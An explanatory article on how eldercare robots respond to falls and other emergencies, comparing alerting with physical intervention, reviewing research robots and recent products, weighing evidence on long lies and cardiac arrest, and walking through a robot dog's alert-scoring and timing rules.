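# Eldercare robots in emergencies: when they should call for help and when they may act

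## What is the difference between alerting and intervening?

Eldercare robots help older people with daily life, at home or in a care home. Most give reminders, make conversation, monitor or carry. They attract interest because the number of old people is growing and there is a shortage of carers. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, cite projections that between 3.4 and 4.0 million Australians will live alone by 2046, and a World Health Organization estimate that about one in three people over 65 falls each year. When someone lives alone, a robot in their home may therefore be the first to detect that something has gone wrong, and its designers must decide in advance what it does next.

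Take a woman of 84 who lives alone. She falls in her kitchen one evening, with a pan on the stove and the front door locked. A robot in the next room picks up the noise, drives to the kitchen and finds her on the floor. It speaks to her and she does not answer. She may have fainted, broken a hip or had a stroke, or she may only be winded, with her hearing aid somewhere under the table. The robot's sensors cannot settle which. Its possible responses form a rough order, from the least forceful to the most:

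1. Observe: keep the camera and microphone on her and note whether she moves.
2. Ask: put a question to her ("Are you okay?") and wait for a reply. This is a safety check.
3. Alert: ring or message her daughter, a call centre or the ambulance service.
4. Talk her through what to do: tell her to lie still, say, or to roll on to her side and crawl to a chair.
5. Change the surroundings: switch off the stove, turn on the lights, unlock the front door.
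6. Touch or move her: roll her over, support her back, lift her.
7. Treat or medicate her: press on a bleeding wound, hand her a tablet, change a dose.

An alert is a message or call that tells a human about a possible emergency and leaves the response to that human. The responder is the human who receives the alert and can act on it, such as a relative, a carer, a call-centre operator or an ambulance crew. An intervention is an act by the robot meant to change the older person's physical or medical state, such as lifting or moving them, giving first aid or changing a dose.

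Spoken instructions and changes to the surroundings, such as turning off a stove or unlocking a door, are harder to classify. They can raise the usual worries about a robot acting alone, which are harm and permission, even though a narrow reading would not count them as interventions because the robot doesn't touch the person or directly change her body. A woman with a broken hip who obeys an instruction to sit up moves the hip, much as if the robot had pulled her up by the arms. The instruction also fits the definition of an intervention because it was meant to change her physical state. Unlocking the door may look like the last step of the alert, since it lets the responder in, but it raises the question of permission because she locked it and anyone, including a thief, can now enter. Turning off the stove is the easiest case, since a wrong guess usually does no more than interrupt her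 cooking.

It helps to compare the responses by whether a mistake can be undone, how much skill the act takes, and who makes the decision.

| Response | Can a mistake be undone? | Skill the robot needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Yes, apart from the loss of privacy | Finding and recognising a person | Nobody yet |
| Ask | Yes | Speech, and understanding a reply | The woman, if she can answer |
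| Alert | Mostly; a second call can cancel the first until somebody has set out | Judging that a call is warranted | The responder |
| Talk her through it | Not once she has moved | First-aid knowledge that fits her injury | The robot, or a responder speaking through it; she can decline |
| Change the surroundings | The switch or lock, yes; whatever followed, perhaps not | A working link to the stove or lock | The robot, a responder, or the woman by earlier agreement |
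| Touch or move her | Often not | Control of force, balance, some judgement of injury | The robot, or a human operating it from elsewhere |
| Treat or medicate her | Often not; a swallowed tablet stays swallowed | Diagnosis as well as dexterity | Ordinarily a clinician; the robot, if it acts alone |

The columns do not rise together. Switching off the stove is fifth on the list, yet it takes less skill and carries less risk than advising someone on how to get up. The last column matters most for the middle of the list, because the nature of those acts depends on who orders them. Suppose a call-centre operator looks through the robot's camera, speaks to the woman, gets no answer and has the robot unlock the door for the crew. The operator has made the decision, and the robot has carried it out. If the robot unlocks the door because its own fall detector went off, no human has judged the case.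 MobiNa, a low-cost research robot, leaves the judgement to people. According to Fraunhofer's *Active, Robot-based Communication Platform*, MobiNa drives to the fallen person while contacting an emergency call centre, and the staff talk with her over the robot's screen and loudspeakers and decide whether she needs further help, and what kind.

Meng and colleagues adopt a set of rules from earlier work on software that acts on a user's behalf: resolve the main uncertainties by dialogue before acting, consider the downsides of acting at the wrong time, and let the user step in. These rules are sound when the robot's owner can talk, but the woman on the kitchen floor does not answer, and her silence could equally mean a stroke or a lost hearing aid. The robot also cannot wait until it is sure, because lying on the floor for hours is itself harmful.

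### Kinds of machine

The available responses depend on the hardware. A worn alarm, either a pendant with a button or a watch that detects falls, can raise an alert from any room if she has it on, but it cannot monitor the stove. A fixed sensor monitors a place instead of a person. World Journal's *在家養老?* ("Growing old at home?"), which retells a Washington Post article, gives the example of Kubo Care, a wall radar for people who will not wear a device. It tracks sleep and activity and notifies a carer when it detects a fall. The same article lists smart locks and iGuard, a device that shuts off a stove automatically, so a household can have the fifth response on the list without owning a robot.

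A talking companion is a speaker or a tabletop device such as ElliQ, which chats and gives health reminders. It can ask questions, call for help and give instructions when the person is within earshot. World Journal reports that Saul Morse, a 78-year-old wheelchair user, was at home late one night when his wife had a stroke in their bedroom and his phone was at the other end of the house. He had linked an Amazon Alexa speaker to his contacts, and he used it to reach his children and the emergency services by voice. Morse noticed the emergency and decided to call for help, and the speaker placed the call. This worked for the couple, but the speaker would not have helped his wife if she had been alone and unable to speak.

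A mobile robot with wheels or legs can go and look, and it can carry a video call with a responder to the person on the floor. A robot with arms can also fetch things and, in principle, touch the person. A humanoid adds a roughly human shape, which in theory suits it to homes laid out for human bodies. But according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report, humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and pose a physical danger to people with limited mobility if the robots trip and fall.

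### Two earlier research robots

The European project CompanionAble, which ran from 2008 to 2012, produced Hector, a wheeled home robot. CORDIS's *Robotic assistance for the elderly*, based on the project's own account, describes how Hector would call a remote response centre if it or the sensors in the house detected a fall. The centre would then handle the emergency. Hector could also control the lights, curtains, windows and heating through the smart home, but its planned response to an emergency was to call for help.

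*Realization and User Evaluation of a Companion Robot* (Schroeter, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) reports trials in which eleven people, most of them in couples where one partner had a memory impairment, spent two days each in test homes in the Netherlands and Belgium. The services it describes include reminders, video calls, mental exercises, and a basket that keeps track of keys and glasses. Fall detection is listed as one of the project's development aims but not as one of these services, so Hector's emergency role is better evidence of what its designers intended than of how well an emergency call would have worked.

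*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes Hobbit, a robot used in private homes. It was 1.25 metres tall, with one arm and a two-finger gripper. The user could declare an emergency by button, touch screen, speech or gesture. Hobbit could also declare one itself if it detected a person falling or lying on the floor, or if it searched for the user and could not find her. If it had located her, it drove close enough for her to reach the water bottle it carried. It then rang a relative or other contact, played a recorded explanation and opened a two-way conversation. Offering the water falls between alerting and intervening, because the user decides whether to take it. The emergency routine did not use the arm, which was for fetching objects and clearing the floor of things she might trip over.

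In trials in Austria, Greece and Sweden in 2015, 18 people aged 75 or over who lived alone were each to keep the Hobbit robot for three weeks. The logs contain 555 emergency calls triggered by the robot and 94 triggered by users, but no real emergency occurred. Bajones attributes the robot's high count to errors in fall detection and to arm movements in the exercise programme, which the software often mistook for a distress gesture. His day-by-day table shows that the emergency function worked fully on 155 of the 268 days of use, partly on 82 and not at all on 31. Picking up objects such as spectacle cases from the floor worked fully on only 14 of those days, so the gripper is too unreliable to be used to lift a person.

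### What machines did in 2025 and 2026

Newer robots have better sensors and speech, but in the published accounts that describe their emergency behaviour in any detail, the robots only send an alert, or send one and keep the person company during the wait. The largest working example uses sensors without a robot. A government-funded programme that began in 2025 in the Luyang district of Hefei, in eastern China, has put door sensors, smoke detectors and similar devices into the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. For example, a community worker is alerted if a door has not moved for more than 24 hours. Family members, community workers and community officials respond to each alert. The district official in charge says there are around a dozen alerts a day, which are not necessarily emergencies, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology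 transforming China's elderly care* (2026). That is roughly one alert per resident every seven weeks, few enough for people to answer in person.

Meng and colleagues built a laboratory prototype of a robot dog on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. When its cameras or microphone pick up signs of trouble, it stops, raises its body slightly, turns its light yellow and asks whether the person is all right. If it receives no reassurance within a set time, it sounds an alarm, speaks a warning and sends alerts, optionally by email or text message. It gives no physical help. The team ran 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, with a single researcher playing the person in difficulty. The trials are good evidence that the rules run as written, but they provide little evidence of how the robot would perform with a frightened older person.

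A university laboratory is piloting Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, in the New Hampshire flat of Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, where reporters watched it work. Brian has a brain injury and dementia, and several times a day the robot leads him through exercises or reminds him to eat and drink. According to World Journal's *實現居家養老願望 機器人是解決之鑰？* ("Are robots the key to growing old at home?"), which retells the Associated Press story, the standard model costs nearly $30,000 and can also fetch a water bottle, hold it while a person drinks through a straw, and help read the small print on a medicine bottle. The tasks in the care plan on the couple's wall are all guidance and prompts for exercise, meals, medicines, the night-time routine and washing. Brenda says she can now leave Brian with the robot while she shops or plays mahjong. Although its observed work is reminding,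 the robot is therefore already taking the place, for an hour or two, of the person who would notice if he fell.

For other products, public information comes mainly from the manufacturer. In April 2026, GROOVE X, the Japanese maker of the small companion robot LOVOT, announced a feature for its LOVOT 3.0 model that responds to possible falls. ASCII.jp's *倒れている人に声をかけ家族へ通知、「LOVOT 3.0」専用機能「転倒時声かけ通知」提供開始へ* reports that the robot photographs a person who is lying down, records the location and returns to check. If the person's posture has not changed, the robot notifies the family's phones, stays beside the person and speaks to them at intervals. Relatives can view the photograph or live video unless the household has chosen privacy mode. The company says the feature is not an emergency call system and may raise false alarms or miss falls.

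Xinhua's *New companion robot brings emotion recognition to elderly care in China* describes Kangbao, a robot that was about to enter trials in care facilities in Chengdu. Its developers say it measures heart rate, blood pressure and temperature within 30 seconds without contact, at over 97 per cent accuracy, and issues alerts about health risks. These figures predate its use with elderly residents. Even if they hold up there, better measurement would improve the alerts, but staff would still have to respond.

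Physical help appears mostly in claims about humanoid robots. In a press release, *ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges* (2026), ZuoWei Technology says its robots Tianshu and Tianji will help with bathing, toileting, feeding and moving about, and monitor safety around the clock. The release gives no trial results and doesn't describe what either robot does when someone falls. In August 2026, Global Times found humanoids doing lighter work in a Shenzhen nursing home. One led residents through tai chi, and another, on wheels, delivered supplies, folded clothes and tidied tabletops.

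## How much does faster help matter?

The robots now in people's homes mostly raise an alert and wait, so their value in an emergency depends on whether earlier help changes the outcome. In a cardiac arrest, a few minutes can decide whether the person lives. The evidence that earlier help matters after a fall is weaker than one might expect, and the benefit depends largely on who else would have noticed and how long the responder takes to arrive.

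### Cardiac arrest, choking and stroke

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes if nobody starts chest compressions. Survival is low almost everywhere. *Emergency total extracorporeal life support versus standard advanced cardiac life support* cites a 2025 international survey in which 3.1 to 20.4 per cent of patients treated by ambulance crews survived. The range was 11.7 to 47.4 per cent when a bystander saw the collapse and the heart was in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct.

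Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, examined how survival varied with delay in 3,723 Dutch patients from this more fortunate group. All had been seen to collapse and were in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a defibrillator can often stop. Each additional minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6 per cent lower chance of leaving hospital alive. The reduction is relative and compounds, so a ten-minute delay leaves 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent, of the original chance. *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors* gives a steeper loss of 10 per cent a minute for patients who receive no chest compressions. Most of the Dutch patients received compressions before the ambulance came, which probably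 explains part of the difference.

An older person who lives alone is worse off than either figure suggests. Stieglis and colleagues excluded unwitnessed arrests because nobody could say when they had begun, and an arrest in someone who lives alone would normally be unwitnessed. A robot could in principle see the collapse and call for help at once, but someone would still have to start compressions and bring a defibrillator. Professional rescuers rarely arrive in under ten minutes, according to *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors*.

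*Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports thirty-day survival of 27.3 per cent when the ambulance crew saw the cardiac arrest happen, 17.5 per cent when a bystander saw it and attempted resuscitation, and 5.0 per cent when a bystander saw it and did not. Survival was still lower in both bystander groups than in the crew-witnessed group after adjustment for the patients' characteristics and the ambulance's response time. A robot that can only call for help might do roughly as much for the patient as a bystander who does not attempt resuscitation. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, estimate from 80,784 Korean cases that bystander resuscitation adds about five percentage points to the chance of surviving with good brain function, although the registry did not record whether a bystander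 had helped in some 70 per cent of otherwise eligible cases.

A fast alert helps more where somebody nearby can respond. In the Dutch region, the dispatch centre sends police, firefighters and local volunteers as well as ambulances. An automated defibrillator, which a lay person can use, gave the first shock in 62 per cent of cases. A volunteer three streets away might reach the woman in the kitchen well before the ambulance, if he could get through the locked door.

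Choking is similar. A completely blocked airway leads to unconsciousness and then cardiac arrest within minutes, so the person needs someone in the room.

A stroke can often still be treated hours after it starts, but more brain tissue dies with every hour of delay. Doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and brain imaging can extend the period for some patients. They count from the time the patient was last known to be well. If a woman has a stroke at six in the morning and her daughter finds her at eight, the doctors may have to count from the previous evening, when the two last spoke. A robot that had heard her talking normally at half past five could help by giving the doctors that time, as well as by calling for help.

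### Hours on the floor

For falls, most of the research concerns the long lie, which usually means being on the floor for an hour or more, unable to get up. The one-hour threshold is a convention, and Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023), in *Concept of the term long lie*, found no standard definition across 22 studies, whose thresholds ran from five minutes to a day or more. They also cite research in which the average wait for help was only nine to twenty minutes, so long lies are among the longest waits in a wide range. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* estimates that one in eight older people who fall has a long lie, while Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients*, put the figure at about one in five. Injury is rarely the main reason people stay on the floor, and many lack the strength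 to get up.

The problem is much more common in extreme old age. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. They lived in their own homes, sheltered housing (flats with a warden on call) or care homes. Sixty-six fell, 265 times in all, and they were alone for 82 per cent of the falls. Of those who fell, 80 per cent were unable to get up without help at least once, and 30 per cent spent an hour or more on the floor at least once.

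In 143 of the falls, the person was alone and unable to get up. Help came within five minutes in only 25 of these cases. In 40 it took an hour or more, and in 26 of those it took more than two hours.

In 141 of the 143 falls, the person had a pendant, a call bell in the room, or both, but in 113 of those falls they did not use it. Thirty-eight of the falls turned into long lies despite the alarm, and in 37 of them nobody had pressed it. The alarm was not always within reach. One participant had taken the pendant off for bed and put it on the bedside table, then fell while undressing and lay on the floor until a newspaper delivery the next morning.

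Others were wearing the alarm but chose not to press it. One woman held back "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another wanted to get up unaided and was annoyed at needing help. Some did not think they were likely to fall, and hung the pendant on the back of a chair. One man's pendant did not work after a power cut. A woman who fell in the street assumed hers would not work outdoors and did not try it. A confused woman believed she had set off the alarm when she had not.

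Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie. It multiplied the odds by about eight, although the sample was small and the plausible range runs from two to 31. This is the best argument for automatic detection, since a robot or sensor can call for help even if the person can't remember or find a button. It would also have called for help for the woman who feared hospital and had decided not to call.

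### Does the time on the floor do the damage?

After adjusting for age, sex and mobility, Fleming and Brayne found that people who had a long lie had about four times the odds of a serious injury and four times the odds of a hospital admission related to a fall. Faster help might not have prevented these outcomes, because whatever kept someone on the floor may also have caused the harm. A broken hip keeps a woman on the floor and sends her to hospital however quickly the crew comes. Dementia stops her from ringing for help and also makes a move to a care home more likely. After adjustment, the link between long lies and moving into care weakened enough that chance could explain it.

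The same difficulty affects the figures in *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996), which covers 367 people whom paramedics in San Francisco identified over 12 weeks. Total mortality was 67 per cent among those helpless for an estimated 72 hours or more, against 12 per cent among those helpless for less than an hour. A massive stroke can both kill someone and prevent them from calling for help. The totals also include people who were already dead when the paramedics arrived, some of whom may have died too soon for any alert to help.

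Two hospital and ambulance studies found little sign that patients who waited longer for help did worse. *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers*, by Cannon, Shaw and colleagues, examined 503 cases in London. Patients who died within 90 days had waited an average of 34 minutes for the ambulance, and survivors 37. Among those still on the floor when the crew arrived, the ones who later died had spent less time there (59 minutes against 98), a difference that could easily be chance. These results are too weak to support the paper's reassurance that long waits do not lead to deaths, because only 14 of the patients still on the floor later died, and averages of under two hours are little guide to the effects of a night on the floor.

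Walters and Baxter, in *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*, reviewed the notes of 370 patients over 80 at a Southampton hospital. They found no strong correlation between time on the floor and creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when muscle breaks down. Laboratory warnings of acute kidney injury appeared in only 4 per cent of cases. However, the notes lacked the time on the floor for 60 patients and the enzyme result for 128.

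A very long lie is likely to cause harm because the person's weight presses on the same skin and muscle for hours, and she gets cold and has nothing to drink. Kubitza and colleagues describe two German studies of patients who had lain for averages of 18.8 hours and 1.9 days, nearly all of whom showed physical effects. The effects were less common where the average was about two hours. A night on the floor is probably harmful in itself, but the harm done by the first hour or two, on a carpet in a warm room, remains uncertain. This affects how long a robot can spend checking before it calls for help.

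A study led from the University of Sheffield is trying to find how long people can lie on the floor after a fall before the wait itself harms them. Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues plan to link ambulance, hospital and death records for about 115,000 calls to the Yorkshire Ambulance Service between April 2019 and March 2023, of which an estimated 16,000 involved a documented long lie. According to the study's entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (2025), the team will group patients by time on the floor and, for each group, divide the number of deaths or other events by the number expected. If the ratio stayed near one up to four hours, for example, and then climbed, that would suggest a threshold at around four hours. But if the people who lay longest were also frailer in ways the records miss, the expected number would be too low for them,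 and the ratio would climb even if lying on the floor did them no harm.

For that reason, a second part of the study, a review of 200 patients' hospital notes, may be as informative as the large dataset. The reviewers will separate injuries from the fall itself, such as fractures, from complications of lying on the floor, such as kidney injury and pressure sores. A long hospital stay for dehydration would be better evidence that the wait did harm than a long stay for a broken hip. The study is limited because the linked records come from one region and include only people for whom somebody called an ambulance. A man whose son lifts him off the floor after three hours would not appear in them. The registry entry, last edited in May 2026, lists the study as recruiting, with no results and a completion date of March 2027.

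### When the ambulance takes hours

A robot's alert shortens only part of the time a person spends on the floor after a fall. That time is the wait until the alarm goes out plus the wait until somebody who can help arrives (lifting the person may take a while longer). The table works this out for four invented cases in which a robot sends its alert two minutes after the fall.

| What would have happened without the robot | Ambulance takes | Total without robot | Total with robot | Time saved |
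|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches a phone after 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 17 minutes | 62% |
| She reaches a phone after 30 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 2 minutes | 10% |
| Her daughter finds her after 10 hours | 15 minutes | 10 hours 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 97% |
| Her daughter finds her after 10 hours | 4 hours | 14 hours | 4 hours 2 minutes | 71% |

If a woman who has fallen could have called for help herself, and the ambulance takes four hours, the robot shortens her time on the floor by a tenth and she still has a long lie. The robot helps most when nobody would otherwise have known she had fallen until morning. That was the usual pattern in Cambridge, where almost everyone who had a long lie had not used the alarm.

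For *Managing “long lies” after falls in care homes*, Kuczawski, Zwerger and colleagues interviewed 15 care home managers in England, who said that long periods on the floor were mostly due to the wait for an ambulance after staff had rung 999. The managers believed that ambulance services gave their residents lower priority because a care home counts as a place of safety. A faster fall detector would do little for a resident whom staff have already found.

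The choice of responder can therefore matter more than the speed of the alert. *Comparing the impact of active floor-rise training with video demonstration* cites an estimate that up to 65 per cent of ambulance call-outs for falls are "lift-assists", where the person needs help getting up but no further medical attention. A neighbour or a local specialist falls team could help the person up sooner than an ambulance with more urgent calls to answer. Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues note that such teams exist in Britain but the evidence for them is limited.

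The advice a person receives during a long wait also matters. Ambulance call handlers in Britain generally tell people who have fallen not to drink until a crew has assessed them, in case they need surgery for a broken hip. Kuczawski, Sampson and colleagues point out that most do not need surgery, and that hours without fluid may cause dehydration and kidney injury. Some organisations recommend sips of water instead. The Hobbit robot brought a water bottle to the person on the floor, but British experts do not yet agree on whether people should drink while they wait for an ambulance.

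Some people can learn to get up on their own after a fall, which removes the wait for help. The same floor-rise paper reports a small randomised trial among older people who already attended exercise classes to prevent falls. After three to five practice sessions, everyone in the training group could get up from lying on their back, while the comparison group did not change. However, people fit enough for an exercise class are not typical of those over 90.

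### Do automatic alerts improve health?

A system may detect falls quickly without bringing help sooner, and faster help may not change how the person recovers. Studies of alarms often measure only one of three things: detection speed, how soon help arrives, or recovery.

The largest recent body of evidence comes from hospitals and care homes. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, reviewed 33 studies, of which 20 tested detection systems such as worn motion sensors, pressure pads in beds and chairs, radar and cameras. The systems improved monitoring but did not consistently reduce falls or injuries. In one trial the rate of injurious falls was 44 per cent lower with the system than without, but the margin of error ran from an 83 per cent reduction to a 79 per cent increase. In another trial the rate was 60 per cent higher,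 with a margin of error from 17 per cent lower to about three times as high. Neither result rules out a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. Only five of the 33 studies were randomised trials, and Lee and colleagues judged four of these to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. They also report that frequent false alarms wear staff down.

These results count against alarms as a means of prevention, but they are less relevant to a robot that finds someone already on the floor. Many hospital systems signal when a patient starts to leave the bed so that a nurse can arrive before the fall, and it makes sense to judge those systems by counting injuries. An alert sent after the fall cannot undo a broken hip, but it might shorten the time on the floor and so reduce dehydration, pressure sores and fear, which an injury count would not show.

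For people at home, Fleming and Brayne mention a few American studies suggesting that personal alarms might pay for themselves by reducing hospital admissions, but few people took them up or kept using them. In their own data, people who were alone and unable to get up used an alarm in 28 falls, and only one or perhaps two of these falls led to a long lie. But the people who managed to press a button were probably more alert and less badly hurt than those who did not, so some of them might have got help quickly without it. A fair test would randomly assign people who live alone to have automatic detection or not, then compare how long they spent on the floor and what happened to them afterwards.

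*Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) describes a staged plan to test Temi, a wheeled robot that patrols bedrooms during evening and night shifts with an infrared camera. If its software detects a resident on the floor, or a fall-prone resident trying to get out of bed, the robot speaks to them and rings a tablet at the nurses' station. Staff then look through the camera, talk to the resident and decide what to do. The plan was to run the robot for three months in three dementia units in Rhode Island with 110 residents. The team wanted it to detect at least 95 per cent of falls, to find more than 30 per cent of them before staff did, and to keep false alerts to no more than 10 per cent of all alerts. The paper reports no results, and Malinsky works for Vigorous Mind, which is developing the system.

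The patrol schedule limits how quickly the robot can find a resident who needs help. It would visit most rooms once or twice an hour. If the visits are evenly spaced, a resident who falls at a random moment waits 15 to 30 minutes on average before the robot sees her, and up to an hour at worst. Residents who fall often would get two or three visits an hour, which cuts the average wait to between 10 and 15 minutes. That is quick enough to prevent most long lies if staff come when the tablet rings, but far too slow for a cardiac arrest.

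The three-month study would measure detection and staff opinion, and the paper describes no comparison group, so even good results would not establish the effect on health. A larger study, planned for 1,000 residents over six months, was meant to address that by measuring response times and hospital admissions after falls.

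## How does a robot decide to raise the alarm?

A robot usually sends an alert only after several steps. Its sensors pick up a sign of trouble, and its software combines that sign with any others. The robot may then go and look. It asks the person whether she is all right, waits for an answer, and sends an alert if she asks for help or says nothing. In a careful design, a human then confirms that the alert has arrived. Most research systems have only some of these steps, and engineers have usually tested them with healthy volunteers who lay down on purpose.

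### Signs of trouble

A detector can look for the fall itself or for a person lying on the floor. Detecting the fall gives its exact time, but a fall lasts only about a second, and a camera or motion sensor can miss it or confuse it with another movement. Someone on the floor is still there a minute later, so the detector gets many chances to find her, whether she fell suddenly or slid slowly off the bed. *Enhancing Home Safety through Multisensory Robotic Detection of Fallen Persons* (Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues, 2025) describes Smart Companion, a robot vacuum cleaner that has a camera and a voice assistant and searches for people lying on the floor while it cleans.

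The robot-dog system of Meng and colleagues looks for both. A webcam and a microphone feed a laptop, whose software watches for four signs:

- Fall: the middle of the body drops by more than 30 per cent of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds.
- Lying: for five seconds, the body is low in the picture and the upper body is more than twice as wide as it is tall.
- Eyes closed: the eyes stay shut for five seconds.
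- Distress speech: the person says one of a list of phrases, such as "I fell" or "I cannot get up".

The software takes a fall into account for 30 seconds after registering it, and a phrase for ten seconds. It takes lying down and closed eyes into account for as long as they last. The team tuned these thresholds to its own laboratory. A camera on a high shelf would need different ones because a person on the floor would appear in a different part of the picture.

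Some researchers are trying to replace such hand-written rules with vision–language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take in both pictures and text. *Vision–Language Model for Fall Detection in Socially Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports that such a model caught most falls without special training, with a few false alarms. The model would serve only as a trigger for a robot to go and check.

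### From a score to a deadline

The robot dog's software adds the signs up into a score, R:

R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

F stands for a fall, L for lying, E for closed eyes and V for distress speech. Each is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if not, and the score cannot go above 1. A score of at least 0.50 counts as "high", 0.70 as "critical" and 0.90 as "severe". The level sets the no-response window, which is how long the robot waits for an answer to a safety check before it sends the alert. Lying and closed eyes are the two weakest signs, and either one alone scores less than 0.50, but the software still treats it as high.

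| Signs present | Score | Level | No-response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed | 0.25 | High, by the extra rule | 60 seconds |
| Lying | 0.35 | High, by the extra rule | 60 seconds |
| Distress speech | 0.50 | High | 60 seconds |
| Fall | 0.55 | High | 60 seconds |
| Lying and eyes closed | 0.60 | High | 60 seconds |
| Fall and eyes closed | 0.80 | Critical | 40 seconds |
| Lying and distress speech | 0.85 | Critical | 40 seconds |
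| Fall and lying | 0.90 | Severe | 20 seconds |
| Fall and distress speech | 1.00 | Severe | 20 seconds |

Any one of the four signs is enough to start a safety check, and the score determines only how long the robot waits for an answer.

When the check begins, the software sets a deadline for the alarm. If another sign appears, the software calculates a second deadline by adding the window for the new level to the current time. It keeps the earlier deadline, so new evidence can never delay the alarm.

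Suppose the woman in the kitchen falls in front of such a camera. The software registers the fall and sets the score at 0.55, and the robot asks "Are you okay?" with the alarm due in 60 seconds. About seven seconds after the fall, she has been lying down long enough for that to count too, and the score rises to 0.90. That score carries a 20-second window, so the new deadline is 27 seconds after the fall. She doesn't answer, and the alarm goes off then. If her eyes had closed at 15 seconds, a new 20-second window would have run until 35 seconds, but the robot would have kept the earlier deadline so that a sign she was getting worse didn't delay the call for help.

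If the camera lost sight of her straight after the fall, the fall would stop counting as evidence after 30 seconds and the score would drop to zero, but the deadline would still trigger the alarm at 60 seconds.

The 33 seconds saved by the shorter window matter little to a woman with a broken hip who then waits an hour for an ambulance. They matter more in a cardiac arrest, where the Dutch figure of 6 per cent a minute implies that a 33-second delay lowers the chance of survival by about 3 per cent in relative terms. But the shorter window gives a woman who is winded or hard of hearing less than half a minute to collect herself and reply. People also lie on the floor after an ordinary fall, so the shortest window would apply to many who need only a little time. Meng and colleagues set the windows by hand and say that older people and carers still have to judge the timing.

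The person can cut the wait short. If she says "help" or presses a button, the robot raises the alarm at once, and if she says "okay" it goes back to normal. A separate "stop" command freezes the robot's body but leaves the alarm running. To end the alarm, she has to say "reset" twice within ten seconds, so that one misheard word cannot cancel it.

After someone says they are okay, the software ignores any sign that was already present until that sign goes away. This stops the robot from asking the same question every minute while someone rests on the sofa, but it is less suitable for someone on the floor. One woman in the Cambridge study wanted to get up unaided and might well have told a robot that she was okay. If she then couldn't get up, the robot would not ask again just because she was still lying there. A simple improvement would be for the robot to ask again if the person is still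 on the floor after ten minutes.

### Why a sleeper could set it off

A webcam picks up the same two signs, stillness and closed eyes, whether a person is asleep on the sofa or unconscious. Meng and colleagues therefore chose weights that give this combination a score of 0.60, which starts a check but does not shorten the 60-second window. This helps only if the sleeper wakes up. If she has taken out her hearing aids for a nap, she may not hear the robot's question, and a minute later it will sound its alarm and alert her contacts.

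Dropping the extra rule for single signs would not solve the problem, because lying and closed eyes together reach the threshold. The robot would also stop checking on someone who sinks slowly to the floor and stays there silently with her eyes open, because the only sign would be lying, which scores 0.35.

The team suggests repeating the question before raising the alarm, and considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa. Sánchez-Girón, Duque-Domingo and colleagues already use furniture this way in *Navegación proactiva para asistencia tras caídas en un robot social* ("Proactive navigation for post-fall assistance in a social robot"). Their software finds beds, sofas and chairs in the picture, measures how far each overlaps with the person, and considers the overlap when judging whether the person has fallen. That should prevent many needless alarms, but a robot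 that treats everyone in bed as asleep will miss strokes that happen there.

### What the robot dog's trials left out

In the 105 automated trials, a computer fed invented signs directly into the decision software. The team ran 21 set-ups five times each, and the software chose the expected level and deadline every time. In the set-ups that ran until the alarm, the alarm came within about a thousandth of a second of the deadline. In the 25 staged trials, one researcher faced the webcam from about 1.2 metres away and acted out five situations five times each. In the trials with a fall followed by lying, the alarm came after an average of 26.86 seconds, as expected from the rules.

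These trials measured the time from when the software registered the first sign to when it entered emergency mode. This excluded the time the camera needed to notice the fall and the time a message took to reach somebody's phone. No older person took part, and the researcher knew what the software was looking for. The trials also included no everyday activities that should not trigger an alarm, such as sitting down heavily or dozing in a chair, so they cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm. Meng and colleagues list such trials as future work.

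The dog played a small part, since the camera, speaker and laptop were all separate from it and it did not walk over to the researcher. The team thinks people may accept a question more readily from a companion they know than from a monitoring device, which is plausible but untested.

### Sending a robot to check a worn alarm

Manufacturers set worn sensors to miss as few falls as possible, which leads to many false alarms. Each alarm usually goes to a call centre, and if it is false, the wearer has to explain that she is fine. *Assessing the Feasibility of Augmenting Fall Detection Systems* (Capra, Sapienza and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a robot in the home should check first. A sensor on the wrist or chest sends its alarm to the robot by radio, and the same radio system locates the wearer and the robot. Either a carer then steers the robot to the wearer and looks through its camera,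 or the robot drives there itself and checks whether to call for help.

With this arrangement, a false alarm leads to a short trip by the robot instead of a call to an emergency centre. Capra and colleagues suggest that a simpler sensor with more false alarms would be acceptable, because the robot would just check more often. The wearer might disagree, since a robot that comes whenever she drops into her armchair could annoy her as much as the calls did. The team tested the fall detector on existing recordings of volunteers and, separately, found that the radio system located its tags to within 20 centimetres, but they did not test the whole sequence with a person on the floor.

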